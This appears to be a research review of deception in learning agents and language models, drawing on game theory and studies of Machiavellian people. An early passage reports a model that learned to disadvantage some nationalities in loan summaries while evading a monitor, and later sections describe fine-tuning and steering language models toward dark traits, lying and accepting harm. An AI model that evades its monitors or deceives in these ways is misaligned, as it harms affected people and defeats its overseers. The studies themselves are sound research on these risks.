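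Some researchers who study deception in trained agents adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner thinks. The top level is the only one at which an animal or person acts because of the effect on another mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. One way to test the dog is for its owner to look sceptical. If the dog keeps whining anyway, it has probably learned a habit.

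It can be hard to tell whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning plans its deception. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, which decided on them. Training rewarded the first model for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The summaries alone do not show whether it planned this concealment or acquired a reflex to write harshly about certain people.

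Researchers who take a functional view reply that they can study deception without settling what goes on inside an agent. Ward and colleagues say their definitions avoid the dispute because they depend only on behaviour. *AI Deception* also judges deception by its effects, but accepts that intention matters when an agent's goals are openly adversarial or its reasoning reveals a strategy. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) agrees that behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks, noting that even old poker programs harmed gamblers. But it argues that these definitions are too coarse to show whether deception explains why a model chose its behaviour.

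A poker program that plays a fixed equilibrium strategy keeps bluffing against an opponent who never folds, so it fails the test that Smith and colleagues propose for the dog. Yet it would have learned not to bluff if its training opponents had never folded. The training process responded to the effect of bluffs on other players, even though the trained program does not.

The intention test of Ward and colleagues depends on what the agent would have done if the effect were already secure. A researcher can check this by running the same network in the altered game or by training a new one there, and the two methods may give different answers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead defines an outcome as intentional if the designers built the algorithm to cause it. By that standard, the deception that Aitchison and colleagues reward with a bonus is clearly intentional,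 though the intention belongs to the designers. A bluff that arises from game reward alone is harder to classify.

Tests on the trained network are more useful for predicting how an agent will play against unfamiliar opponents. An agent that bluffs by habit will keep bluffing when it stops working, while one that tracks its opponent's beliefs will change its play. AlphaExploitem is closer to the second kind because it adjusts its play to earlier hands, although a record of an opponent's bets is not a model of their beliefs.

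Researchers have also looked for signs of deception inside the networks. Ahn and colleagues cite work by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who used a language model's internal activity to detect deception in a text version of Among Us. To check such a detector, researchers need examples already known to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough of these, and that a model playing an assigned liar may only be following instructions.

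## What game theory says about when deception can last

An agent may learn to deceive only because its training opponents never learned to recognize deception. Researchers can check for this with game theory, which describes play among opponents who already know each other's strategies.

### Why equilibrium leaves no one to fool

Suppose a professor writes to an employer about 30 students. Ten are strong and 20 are weak, but only the professor knows which. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. The professor gets 1 for every student hired, whatever their ability.

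If the employer trusts the letters, the professor recommends all 30 students and the employer loses 10. An employer who knows this ignores the letters and hires nobody. Both sides end up with nothing, although honest letters would have earned each of them 10.

If 20 of the 30 were strong instead, the employer would hire everyone and gain 10, still without relying on the letters. It would misjudge ten students, but it would be right that two-thirds of the 30 are strong. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains why messages between opponents convey no information in any equilibrium. If a message were informative, the receiver would use it to gain at the sender's expense, so the sender would do better to make it uninformative. Yet he notes that deception is common in practice and often works.

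Some theorists still find deception in equilibrium because they define it differently. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message deceptive if the sender could have sent another that left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. In Kuhn poker, a first player might bet every King and a third of their Jacks. By Sobel's definition, betting a Jack is then deceptive when the opponent holds the Queen, because a check would have revealed the Jack.

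The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether a predator that copies its prey's mating signal is still deceptive once the prey has accounted for the mimics. The answer depends on how deception is defined, but the definition does not explain why a receiver would keep making the same mistake.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff and commits nobody to anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what such messages can convey when the sender's and receiver's interests partly overlap.

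In one example, a factory manager knows the plant's hazard level, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and reports it to an inspector, who sets the precautions. At hazard level m, the manager wants precautions of m and the inspector wants m + a. If a = 0.1 and the inspector took reports literally, the manager would report a figure 0.1 too low. The inspector would learn to add 0.1, the manager would then report an even lower figure, and exact reporting would break down.

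A vague report can survive. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected a proof in the paper but confirmed its theorem.) The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) work out the boundaries between intervals when each side's loss is the square of its distance from the precautions it wants. An inspector who learns the interval chooses its midpoint plus a. At each boundary, the manager must be indifferent between the reports on either side, which gives:

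next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary − 4a

With two intervals and a = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.7. A "low" report leads to precautions of 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45, and a "high" report to 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.95. A manager at 0.7 is equally far from both levels, and one below 0.7 prefers to report "low". Neither report is a lie, and the inspector learns something from each.

A third interval would need a boundary at 1.07, which is off the scale. If a is 0.01, an equilibrium can have up to seven different reports. If a is 0.25 or more, it can have only one, and the inspector learns nothing from it. Even when the two sides' interests are close, there is also an equilibrium in which the inspector ignores everything the manager says.

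### Costly signals and the Sidney game

Signals can be more reliable when sending them places a burden on the sender. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that this burden is necessary for honesty, an idea known as the handicap principle. *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) cites an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when the burden was large and disappeared when it was small.

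John Maynard Smith illustrated the idea with the Sir Philip Sidney game, named after the Elizabethan poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. A donor has water, and a beneficiary may or may not be thirsty. Only the beneficiary knows which. Giving the water away lowers the donor's chance of survival from 1 to U. A beneficiary who gets water survives. Without it, a thirsty one dies and one who isn't thirsty survives with probability V. Signalling lowers the beneficiary's own chance of survival by a fraction c. The two are relatives, so each also values the other's survival, weighted by their relatedness r:

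fitness = own survival + r × the other's survival

Take U = 0.9, V = 0.8, r = 0.4 and c = 0.25, with a donor who gives water only in response to a signal. The beneficiary's fitness is:

| Beneficiary | Signals and gets water | Stays silent and gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 0.75 + 0.36 = 1.11 | 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Not thirsty | 0.75 + 0.36 = 1.11 | 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 |

Only a thirsty beneficiary gains by signalling. The donor gets 1.20 by giving to a beneficiary who signals and 1.00 by refusing, but 1.30 by giving to one who is silent and 1.32 by refusing. Honest signalling is therefore an equilibrium. If the signal were free, a beneficiary who wasn't thirsty would lie, because signalling would get it 1.36.

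Maynard Smith overlooked another equilibrium of the game, in which the beneficiary never signals and the donor always gives. With these numbers, the beneficiary gets 1.36 whether thirsty or not. If the beneficiary is equally likely to be thirsty or not, the donor gets 1.30 instead of an average of 1.26, so both are better off.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had two Q-learning agents play the game. The beneficiary could stay silent, signal weakly at a cost of 0.25, or signal strongly at a cost of 0.75. Each pair played 500 rounds, the first 50 at random, and the researchers ran each setting 1,000 times. They predicted that the beneficiary would stay silent in every case. These are the results for the learning settings that worked best:

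| r | V | U | Prediction for the donor | Runs where the beneficiary learned silence | Runs where the donor learned as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Always keep | 83.3% | 97.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Always give | 46.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Always give | 82.4% | 48.2% |

The most common strategies matched the silent equilibria in all three cases, and none matched Maynard Smith's honest signalling. In the second case, the beneficiary learned something other than silence in more than half the runs. The donor nearly always gave anyway, so any signals the beneficiary sent were mostly wasted effort rather than successful lies. In the third case, the donor alternated between giving and keeping in 38.5 percent of runs. Giving to a beneficiary who wasn't thirsty was worth only 0.175 more than keeping, so the better choice was harder to learn.

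These results are poor evidence against honest signalling. The beneficiary in each experiment was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so it had no changing need to reveal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue that signalling never benefits the signaller, but they compare it with silence while holding the donor's action fixed, and the point of a signal is to change that action. They say the donor sees the signal before choosing, but under their learning rule the donor's choice depends on what both agents did in the previous round. A fairer test would vary the beneficiary's thirst from round to round and let the donor respond to the current signal.

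### Victims who reason only so far

Crawford explains successful deception by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead. They start from the literal meaning of a message and then adjust for the other side's motives. He describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver wanted to match the number the sender saw, while the sender wanted the receiver's choice to be higher than that number by an amount b.

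Suppose a sender wants the receiver's estimate to exceed the truth by b. If the sender expects the receiver to believe the report, the sender adds b to the truth. A receiver who expects this subtracts b, a sender who expects that adds 2b, and so on. When b was 2, receivers would ignore the reports in every equilibrium. In practice, senders exaggerated, but their reports still correlated with the truth, and receivers believed them more than they should have. Reports conveyed less information as b rose, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

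Sophisticated players can also fool one another if there are few of them. In Crawford's model of military feints, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that misleads the most common type of limited receiver. The message may also mislead a sophisticated receiver, because it responds to a population of mostly limited senders. When most players on both sides are sophisticated, the feint has no effect on the outcome.

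Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, model a different limitation. Their victim knows how people behave on average across a group of situations, but not in each one. This is still an equilibrium theory because the averages are correct.

In their main example, some people are manipulative and others are not. When nothing is at stake, only the non-manipulative ones look others in the eye. When something is at stake, everybody does. A victim who lumps the two situations together calculates:

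P(not manipulative | eye contact) = μ / [μ + α(1 − μ)]

Here μ is the share of people who are not manipulative and α is the share of encounters with something at stake. If μ is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the victim is 83 percent confident that someone who makes eye contact is not manipulative. But when something is at stake, eye contact is uninformative, and the correct figure is 50 percent.

If the victim grants a favour at 70 percent confidence or more, the trick works until α rises above about 0.43. Above that, manipulators make eye contact so often on average that it no longer gives the victim enough confidence. More data of the same kind would not help the victim, because the average is already accurate. Ettinger and Jehiel connect the mistake to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much a situation affects behaviour. They applied the theory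 to bargaining in *A Theory of Deception* (2010).

They later tested it on people in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021). Some senders had a reason to mislead receivers, and one period mattered more than the others. About a quarter of the time, these senders told the truth until that period and then lied. This tactic earned more than the senders' other strategies, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not on their guard. The results fit a model in which three-quarters of the subjects reasoned coarsely, but not the standard equilibrium.

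The theory's main weakness is that it does not explain where the categories come from, so a theorist who can choose them freely can explain almost any deception after the fact. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) identifies explaining the categories as a next step for research.

### Players who misunderstand the game

In a hypergame, players may have different ideas of what game they are playing, or not realise they are in one. In *Information-theoretic models of deception*, Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018) credit the definition to Bennett and say it allows for false beliefs, deception and surprise.

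Suppose the employer thinks that the professor cares only about accurate placements. Trusting the letters is sensible in the game the employer imagines, but in the real game the professor recommends all 30 students. The employer loses 10, even though each side chooses well for the game it has in mind.

This explains how a deception can succeed once, but not why it would last. The employer expects every recommended student to be strong, but two-thirds turn out to be weak. To explain a lasting deception, the model would also have to include a reason the employer does not learn from this, perhaps that it rarely sees how its recruits perform.

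### Senders who commit to what they reveal

The professor can do much better by making a binding commitment to a rule for writing the letters. This is called Bayesian persuasion, and the sender is a Stackelberg leader. Suppose the professor commits to recommending all ten strong students and ten of the 20 weak ones, chosen at random. Half of the recommended students are strong, so the employer breaks even by hiring them. The commitment gets 20 students hired, compared with ten under complete honesty and none under cheap talk.

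The receiver will follow a recommendation only if doing so is at least as good as the alternative:

Σ P(state) × P(recommendation | state) × (payoff from following it − payoff from the alternative) ≥ 0

For the professor's letters, this is 1/3 × 1 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 × (−1) = 0. Recommending an eleventh weak student would make the sum negative, and the employer would stop hiring.

The letter for a weak student is deceptive by Sobel's definition, because without it the employer would know that the student was weak. But the employer knows that half of the recommended students are weak, and it does no worse than it would without any letters.

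*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the model from yes-or-no recommendations to ordinary language. One language model reads a description of a student and writes a letter, and another decides whether to accept the student. The strategies are prompts, which can control, for example, how much detail the letter includes. The program plays a few of each side's prompts against the other side's and finds an equilibrium among them. It then searches for a better prompt for each side and repeats.

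Li and colleagues tested the method on recommendation letters, courtroom exchanges and law enforcement. It reproduced the classic results in simple cases and found effective persuasion strategies in longer dialogues. However, the method assumes that the commitment is kept, and a real professor could quietly recommend one more weak student than promised. They argue that something close to commitment can arise when the two sides deal with each other for a long time and learn each other's strategies.

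### How many deceivers a population can support

In evolutionary models, strategies with higher payoffs become more common. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models three strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who also help. Helping lowers their own payoff by c and raises their partner's by b. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers also never help, but they conceal this, which lowers their payoff by d.

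Conditional cooperators sometimes make mistakes. They help honest defectors in a share s of interactions. They also fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q, so they help deceivers in a share q + s − qs. Take b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2, q = 0.8 and d = 0.1. In a population made up almost entirely of conditional cooperators, each type earns:

- Conditional cooperator: 1.5 − 0.5 = 1
- Tactical deceiver: 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.1 = 1.16
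- Honest defector: 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

The cooperators can keep out honest defectors but not deceivers. Once deceivers have taken over, they have nobody left to exploit, and honest defectors replace them because concealment lowers the deceivers' payoff. If cooperators recognise deceivers half the time, a deceiver earns only 0.8 and cannot spread.

Deceivers can last if deception becomes harder as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson modelled this by setting q to 1 minus the share of deceivers. With the other numbers unchanged, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Doubling the cost of concealment to 0.2 cuts the deceivers' share to about 32 percent.

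The model suggests that species with more kinds of cooperation should deceive more often. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species, scoring each from 0 to 3 for whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps raise others' young. Species with higher scores had more reports of deception, even after they controlled for brain anatomy and how much scientists had studied each species. Neocortex size, which Byrne and Corp had found to predict deception, had no significant effect in this analysis. But almost all the reports were anecdotes, and McNally and Jackson call the result initial support for their hypothesis.

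A small number of deceivers can do lasting damage. In one simulation by Kopp and colleagues, 50 agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and deceivers replaced their partners' memories of recent moves with random ones. Even a few deceivers allowed agents that always defected to dominate the population. The deceivers then declined, because ordinary defectors benefited from the confusion without giving up any of their payoff to create it. Deception was not sustainable if it reduced a deceiver's payoff by more than about 0.2 per game, a small amount compared with the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation. When deception carried no penalty, cooperation collapsed completely.

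Punishing deceivers can help, depending on who does it. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, modelled groups whose members could contribute to a shared fund. Without deceivers, agents who contributed and also punished defectors made up more than 99 percent of the population. The researchers then added deceivers, who avoided this punishment by pretending to contribute. The contributing strategies together fell to about 19 percent, while deceivers and open defectors rose to 62 percent.

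Adding separate investigators to catch deceivers made little difference. Cooperation recovered to 77 percent when the same agents investigated deceivers and punished defectors individually, but only if agents always copied more successful strategies. With slightly less reliable copying, cooperation reached 28 percent. The two copying rules gave nearly identical results in the other versions of the game, so the recovery may be fragile. Deception also prevailed when deceivers had the highest possible communication skill.

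### Were the victims just undertrained?

A sceptic could conclude that learned deception mostly shows a gap in the victim's training. Some earlier results support this. In Rescue the General, blue soldiers eventually did as well against reds trained to deceive as against other reds. The language model that learned to hide from Gemma was no better at hiding from an opponent it had never met.

Researchers could test this objection by freezing the deceiver and training a new victim against it until the victim stops improving. If the deceiver's advantage disappears, it depended on the first victim's inexperience. An equilibrium bluffer would pass this test because its results do not depend on the opponent's mistakes. Spies in Avalon would also keep some of their advantage, since even perfect loyal players cannot always identify them.

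The reply to the sceptic is that real opponents are never fully trained. Crawford accepts that players can learn an equilibrium if they repeat the same game often enough, but argues that people usually take shortcuts when they reason about a new situation. He cites a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues in which each player had partial information about which bets would pay. In the only sensible equilibrium, nobody bets, because one player's willingness to bet suggests that the other should expect to lose. About half of the subjects bet anyway.

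This reply shows that deception can work on people, but people and undertrained networks may make different mistakes, so a trick that works on one may fail on the other. The sceptic's objection is therefore most serious for agents that researchers have tested only against their training partners. It is much weaker for Ataraxos, whose bluffs still worked against a Stratego world champion who had spent three weeks looking for its weaknesses.

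## How the models compare with Machiavellian people

Ataraxos can fool a world champion at Stratego, but we cannot tell from this whether it plays as a manipulative person would. Psychologists have watched people with Machiavellian personalities play trust games, ultimatum games and poker, which are similar enough to the games learning agents play to allow a comparison.

### What the questionnaires ask

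Christie and Geis developed the Mach-IV, the best-known test of the trait. People rate their agreement with 20 statements on a seven-point scale, and half of the statements are scored in reverse. *Machiavellian Individuals’ Reciprocation Tend to Be Smaller in a Trust Game* (Szijjártó, Kocsor and Bereczkei, 2018) gives the range of scores as 40 to 160. Christie and Geis counted scores above 120 as high and below 80 as low. Someone who gave the neutral answer every time would score 100.

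Studies have differed in how reliable they found the Mach-IV, so some researchers prefer the newer Machiavellian Personality Scale. *Machiavelli as a poker mate* (Palomäki, Yan and Laakasuo, 2016) used its 16 statements, such as "I enjoy having control over other people", which cover amorality, distrust of others, and desire for control and status. Amorality and distrust resemble the immorality and views categories in Christie and Geis's scheme. The two desires are harder to find in a learning agent, which seeks control or status only if they bring it more reward.

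Psychologists group Machiavellianism with narcissism and psychopathy as the "Dark Triad". Narcissistic people have a grand view of themselves and feel entitled to special treatment, while psychopathic people are callous and impulsive. The three traits overlap, and people with any of them are more willing than most to gain at others' expense.

Machiavellian people differ from people high in psychopathy or narcissism mainly in their self-control. Palomäki and colleagues cite a study by Jones and Paulhus in which impulsiveness was associated with psychopathy and narcissism but not with Machiavellianism. According to *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact*, people high in psychopathy disregard signs of punishment, while Machiavellian people are especially sensitive to them. A learning agent's discount factor is roughly comparable to self-control. A patient agent that stays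 loyal to an ally for a later reward is more Machiavellian than an impatient one that robs the ally at once.

### How high scorers play

Christie and Geis's 1970 book collects 38 studies, many of them based on games such as the Con Game and the Ten Dollar Game. People who scored high on Machiavellianism lied and bluffed more than low scorers, and did so more successfully. They also stayed emotionally detached, which the researchers called the "cool syndrome". Machiavellianism scores were unrelated to intelligence, so high scorers did not win simply by being cleverer.

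Szijjártó and colleagues used a trust game. The first player gets 1,000 Hungarian forints (about $4) and can send any part of it to the second player. The amount doubles on the way, and the second player can then return some of it. Students played each role once for real money, against an experimenter they took for another student. The table shows the average amounts, in forints, for low and high scorers, along with what a player who cared only about money would do if they expected the same of their partner:

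| | Sent as first player | Returned as second player |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 547 | 514 |
| High scorers | 532 | 427 |
| Purely selfish player | 0 | 0 |

High scorers trusted their partner about as much as low scorers did, but returned 17 percent less and ended up with 6 percent more money. The trait explained only about 4 percent of the variation in how much people returned. The "high" group included anyone who scored above 103, barely over the neutral point. The number of participants is unclear, since the abstract gives 80, the methods section gives 116 and the comparison in the table covers 76.

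The last row is the most important for the comparison with the models. The partner is anonymous and the game is over, so an agent that maximised its own payoff would return nothing. High scorers returned most of the amount that low scorers returned, so they behaved much more like other people than like such an agent.

Machiavellian people behave more like such an agent when others can punish them. In *The Dark Side of Personality*, Engelmann, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested 179 people in trust games with and without punishment. The investor and the trustee each started with 20 Swiss francs. The investor could send 10 francs, which were tripled to 30 before reaching the trustee. In the games with punishment, the investor could then spend money to punish the trustee, who lost 5 francs for every franc spent. People with an antisocial profile, which combined high Machiavellianism with low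 empathy and trustworthiness, trusted less and returned less than others when there was no punishment. They trusted more and returned more when punishment was possible, and no other personality profile was associated with such a large change.

A purely selfish trustee would also adjust to the threat of punishment. Suppose a trustee with 50 francs can avoid punishment by returning 20, while returning nothing leads with probability q to a punishment that takes everything. Returning 20 leaves the trustee with 30 francs, and returning nothing leaves 50(1 − q) on average, so returning the money is better when q is above 0.4. The Learned Deviator followed the same logic in Diplomacy, breaking its contracts only when the other players were too weak to retaliate.

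The profile in this experiment is broader than Machiavellianism, but *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* describes a similar result for Machiavellianism itself. People who scored high on the trait gave the least when nobody could retaliate, and gave much more when someone could. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to put into a shared fund, they also earned more than low scorers by constantly watching their opponents and adjusting.

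Palomäki and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Meyer that used ultimatum games. High scorers accepted unfair offers more often than low scorers in a single round, but resisted exploitation over repeated rounds. Alon's level 0 receiver behaves similarly, refusing low offers only when it predicts that refusing will improve later ones.

Poker is a good test of bluffing because players consider bluffing legitimate. Palomäki and colleagues gave 490 online poker players four simulated hands with cards so weak that betting rarely made sense except as a bluff. On average the players bluffed 45 percent of the time, and Machiavellianism made no significant difference to how often they bluffed. But players who scored higher on Machiavellianism made larger bluffs. Each extra point on the seven-point scale added about $11 to an average bluff of $202, or about $8 after the researchers allowed for age, gender,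 education and income. The trait alone explained only about 2 percent of the variation in bluff size.

Palomäki and colleagues also expected high scorers to be less upset when an opponent trapped them by playing a strong hand as if it were weak, but high scorers reported being more upset. This reaction is hard to reconcile with the "cool syndrome" and has no counterpart in a poker program.

### Mind-reading, effort and depth of reasoning

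Many of the models give the deceiver a better understanding of other minds than the victim has. Alon and colleagues made this part of their definition of deception. The evidence that Machiavellian people have this advantage is mixed. *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?* cites one study of adults that found no link between the trait and mind-reading, another that found high scorers were worse at it, and others that found they were excellent at it. Studies of children who deceive also conflict, with these children doing better on tests of understanding false beliefs but worse on tests of noticing a social blunder.

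Machiavellian people seem to care less about what others feel. *The Nexus of the Dark Triad Personality Traits With Cyberbullying* links the trait to lower empathy and greater callousness, although findings on emotional intelligence are mixed. Machiavellian people may not need an unusually accurate model of other minds. In the public goods game, they watched their opponents and adjusted, which is closer to how AlphaExploitem uses the record of earlier hands than to how Alon's buyer plans by reasoning about a seller's beliefs.

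Most of the models also assume that deceiving takes no effort and causes no guilt. McNally and Jackson's model is an exception, because it penalises deceivers for concealment. High scorers seem to fit the usual assumption, since they report less effort and less guilt when they lie.

Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel (2026), in *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior*, tested whether lying is less demanding for Machiavellian people. They recorded the brain activity of 114 people who had rated plans such as getting married or learning an instrument. Each person then saw the plans they most and least wanted and pressed a button to say whether they wanted them, answering truthfully in some blocks and lying in others.

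Participants took an average of 1.10 seconds to lie and 0.83 seconds to answer truthfully. Lying also changed two brain signals, one related to mental workload and the other to conflict between possible responses. None of these differences varied significantly with Machiavellianism. A third signal, related to strategic monitoring, suggested that lying might be easier for people with high Machiavellianism scores, but the overall effect fell just short of significance.

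This is evidence against effortless lying, but only for one kind of lie. The experimenters told people when to lie, the lies fooled nobody, and a successful lie earned nothing. Most participants also had moderate scores. Guilt may matter more than effort. Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier work by Panasiti and colleagues in which high scorers seemed to feel less moral conflict when deceiving.

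A modeller could represent either burden by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it misleads someone. In the fruit game, misleading the seller by picking the apple earns the level 1 buyer 1.5 more than picking the orange, so any penalty above 1.5 would make the buyer choose honestly. If Machiavellian people differ from others mainly in feeling less guilt, the modeller would give them a smaller penalty, not a deeper understanding of the seller.

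The most sophisticated buyer in that game reasons at level 3. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate by Camerer and colleagues that people reason 1.6 levels deep on average. Level 0 on Camerer's scale, a player who does not reason about anyone else, is roughly level −1 on Alon's. The average person would therefore fall between Alon's level 0 seller, who believes the trick, and the level 1 buyer, who invents it. Few people would reason as far as the sceptical level 2 seller, let alone the level 3 buyer who responds to that scepticism.

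Models of limited reasoning fit some human play, including the exaggerated messages in the experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. But Alon's buyers and sellers are simulated, and their choices aren't based on human data. The estimate of 1.6 is for people in general, so we can't tell from it whether people who score high on Machiavellianism reason more deeply than others.

### Language models with dark traits

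Researchers can also give a language model the trait and see how it behaves. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. The Machiavellian set had only 36 examples, each pairing a statement from the Mach-IV or the Machiavellian Personality Scale with the most Machiavellian answer, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". They made similar sets for narcissism and psychopathy and used them on seven models.

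They then tested the models on a different questionnaire, on moral dilemmas and in a game where the model could lie to a receiver for a higher payoff. These were the averages:

| | Before fine-tuning | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism score | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy score | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
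| Accepted harm that no greater good could justify | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Lies told, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

Learning to answer questionnaires therefore affected much more than questionnaire answers, but it did not produce three distinct characters. All three versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had trained, and the version trained for Machiavellianism lied least.

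Lulla and colleagues compared these results with those of 318 people, 277 of whom completed all the tasks. Lying in the game helped to predict people's narcissism but not their Machiavellianism, which the researchers consider a parallel with the models. The parallel is weak because their formula for narcissism, when tested on people whose data had not been used to build it, was slightly less accurate than guessing the average score. The differences in lying between the three versions of the models were also small compared with the variation within each version.

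Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, altered the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B instead of training it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into often interpretable features. By comparing the model's activity when it answered as a ruthless character and as a kind one, they found three features related to manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. They then strengthened these features.

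The model's average score for dark behaviour in 12 invented situations rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale. For example, the model became much more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage. But its scores on the two situations about deception stayed at 1, and it lied no more than before in a sender-receiver game. Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception may depend on different mechanisms, perhaps because safety training has focused on honesty.

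The sender-receiver game is poor evidence for how the model compares with Machiavellian people. The model's answers did not change when its prompt described it as "a deeply Machiavellian person". It also sent the same message when the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, so it was probably not responding to the payoffs.

The two deception situations are better evidence. With the Machiavellian prompt, the average over all 12 situations was 4.83, so even if the other ten all scored 5, these two averaged at least 4. The model could therefore give deceptive answers in these situations, but strengthening the features did not make it do so.

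Whether deception stayed flat also depends on what counts as deception. In one of the two situations, which resembles Ada's sale, the model still refused to hide a car's defect from a buyer. But it became more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it benefited from it (from 2.0 to 3.6), and it became willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both could count as deception by silence, though Berg and Lulla classify the first as exploitation and treat the second as a moral dilemma.

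### Do questionnaire answers predict play?

Berg and Lulla also tried features they had found by searching for labels such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts". Strengthening these raised the model's Dark Triad score from 2.56 to 2.96 but left its behaviour in the 12 situations essentially unchanged. They conclude that such features change a model's self-reports but not its behaviour.

The study's own moral dilemmas complicate this conclusion. Amplifying the same dark features raised the share of dilemmas in which the model accepted harm from 20 percent to about 50 percent. But suppressing them also raised it, to nearly 40 percent, so almost any interference with the model may change its answers. The results came from one model, with five trials for each setting.

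In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) found another gap between words and choices. They gave 17 language models personality descriptions at five levels of general selfishness and had them play one-round ultimatum games over €40. The proposer could split the money equally or keep €32 and offer €8. The responder had to accept or refuse the €8.

The proportion of the models' offers that were equal fell from 91 percent at the least selfish level to 17 percent at the most selfish. Among people grouped by their questionnaire scores, it fell from 90 to 34 percent. The models' acceptance of the €8 changed much less, from 69 percent at the least selfish level to 92 percent in the middle and 75 percent at the most selfish, but the share of their stated reasons that mentioned "fairness" fell from 89 to 9 percent.

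The proposers may partly have been following instructions, because telling a model to pursue its own interests ruthlessly almost tells it which offer to make. The human comparison for responders is confusing because Ferraz and colleagues write in their introduction that people with darker personalities accept more unfair offers, but their results show these people accepting far fewer.

Questionnaires are an imperfect guide to people's play too. McAuliffe et al. (2018) found that 276 people's choices in dictator and trust games were moderately associated with self-reports and peer reports of their altruism, trust and trustworthiness. When 200 of the participants returned for a second session, the associations were no longer significant. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experience with the games changes which traits the choices measure. This makes it harder to compare people with learning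 agents, which may have played their game millions of times.

### Does the label add anything?

The main objection to calling these agents Machiavellian is that every reward maximiser is self-interested. An agent trained only on its own reward will exploit others whenever doing so increases that reward and it can learn how, whether or not its designer calls it Machiavellian. The label would be useful only if it predicted something that self-interest does not. Clempner's manipulators, for example, do nothing that an ordinary Stackelberg leader would not.

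Researchers have a similar doubt about people. Ferraz and colleagues describe ten studies by Hilbig and Thielmann, with more than 10,000 participants. What the dark traits have in common predicted selfish choices in eight economic games, and the individual traits added little to the prediction. If calling people Machiavellian explains little about their play in these games beyond calling them selfish, the label is unlikely to explain more about agents.

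The agents also lack much of what the trait involves. They have no emotions, which seem to matter a great deal in people. Across six studies, Levine, Bitterly and colleagues (2018) found in *Who Is Trustworthy?* that a tendency to feel guilt predicted trustworthiness better than various other personality measures did.

The models also leave out cynicism, though it would be easy to add. Suppose an investor in Engelmann's game thinks that the trustee will return 20 francs with probability p and nothing otherwise. Sending 10 francs brings back 20p francs on average, so a selfish investor should send them only if p is above one half. A selfish investor who thinks 40 percent of people are trustworthy will keep the money, while one who thinks 70 percent are will send it. A model can therefore represent cynicism as a low starting estimate of p. Clempner instead uses cynicism to divide players into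 leaders and followers, so no player has a cynical belief. It is less clear that high scorers act on such a belief. They sent as much as low scorers in the experiment by Szijjártó and colleagues, but Palomäki and colleagues cite another trust-game study, by Burks and colleagues, in which high scorers trusted less.

Many of the models leave out reputation because the players meet once or always face the same opponent, whereas a manipulative person lives among people who talk to one another. Tennant's agents could see a candidate's last move when they chose partners, but gossip would reveal much more.

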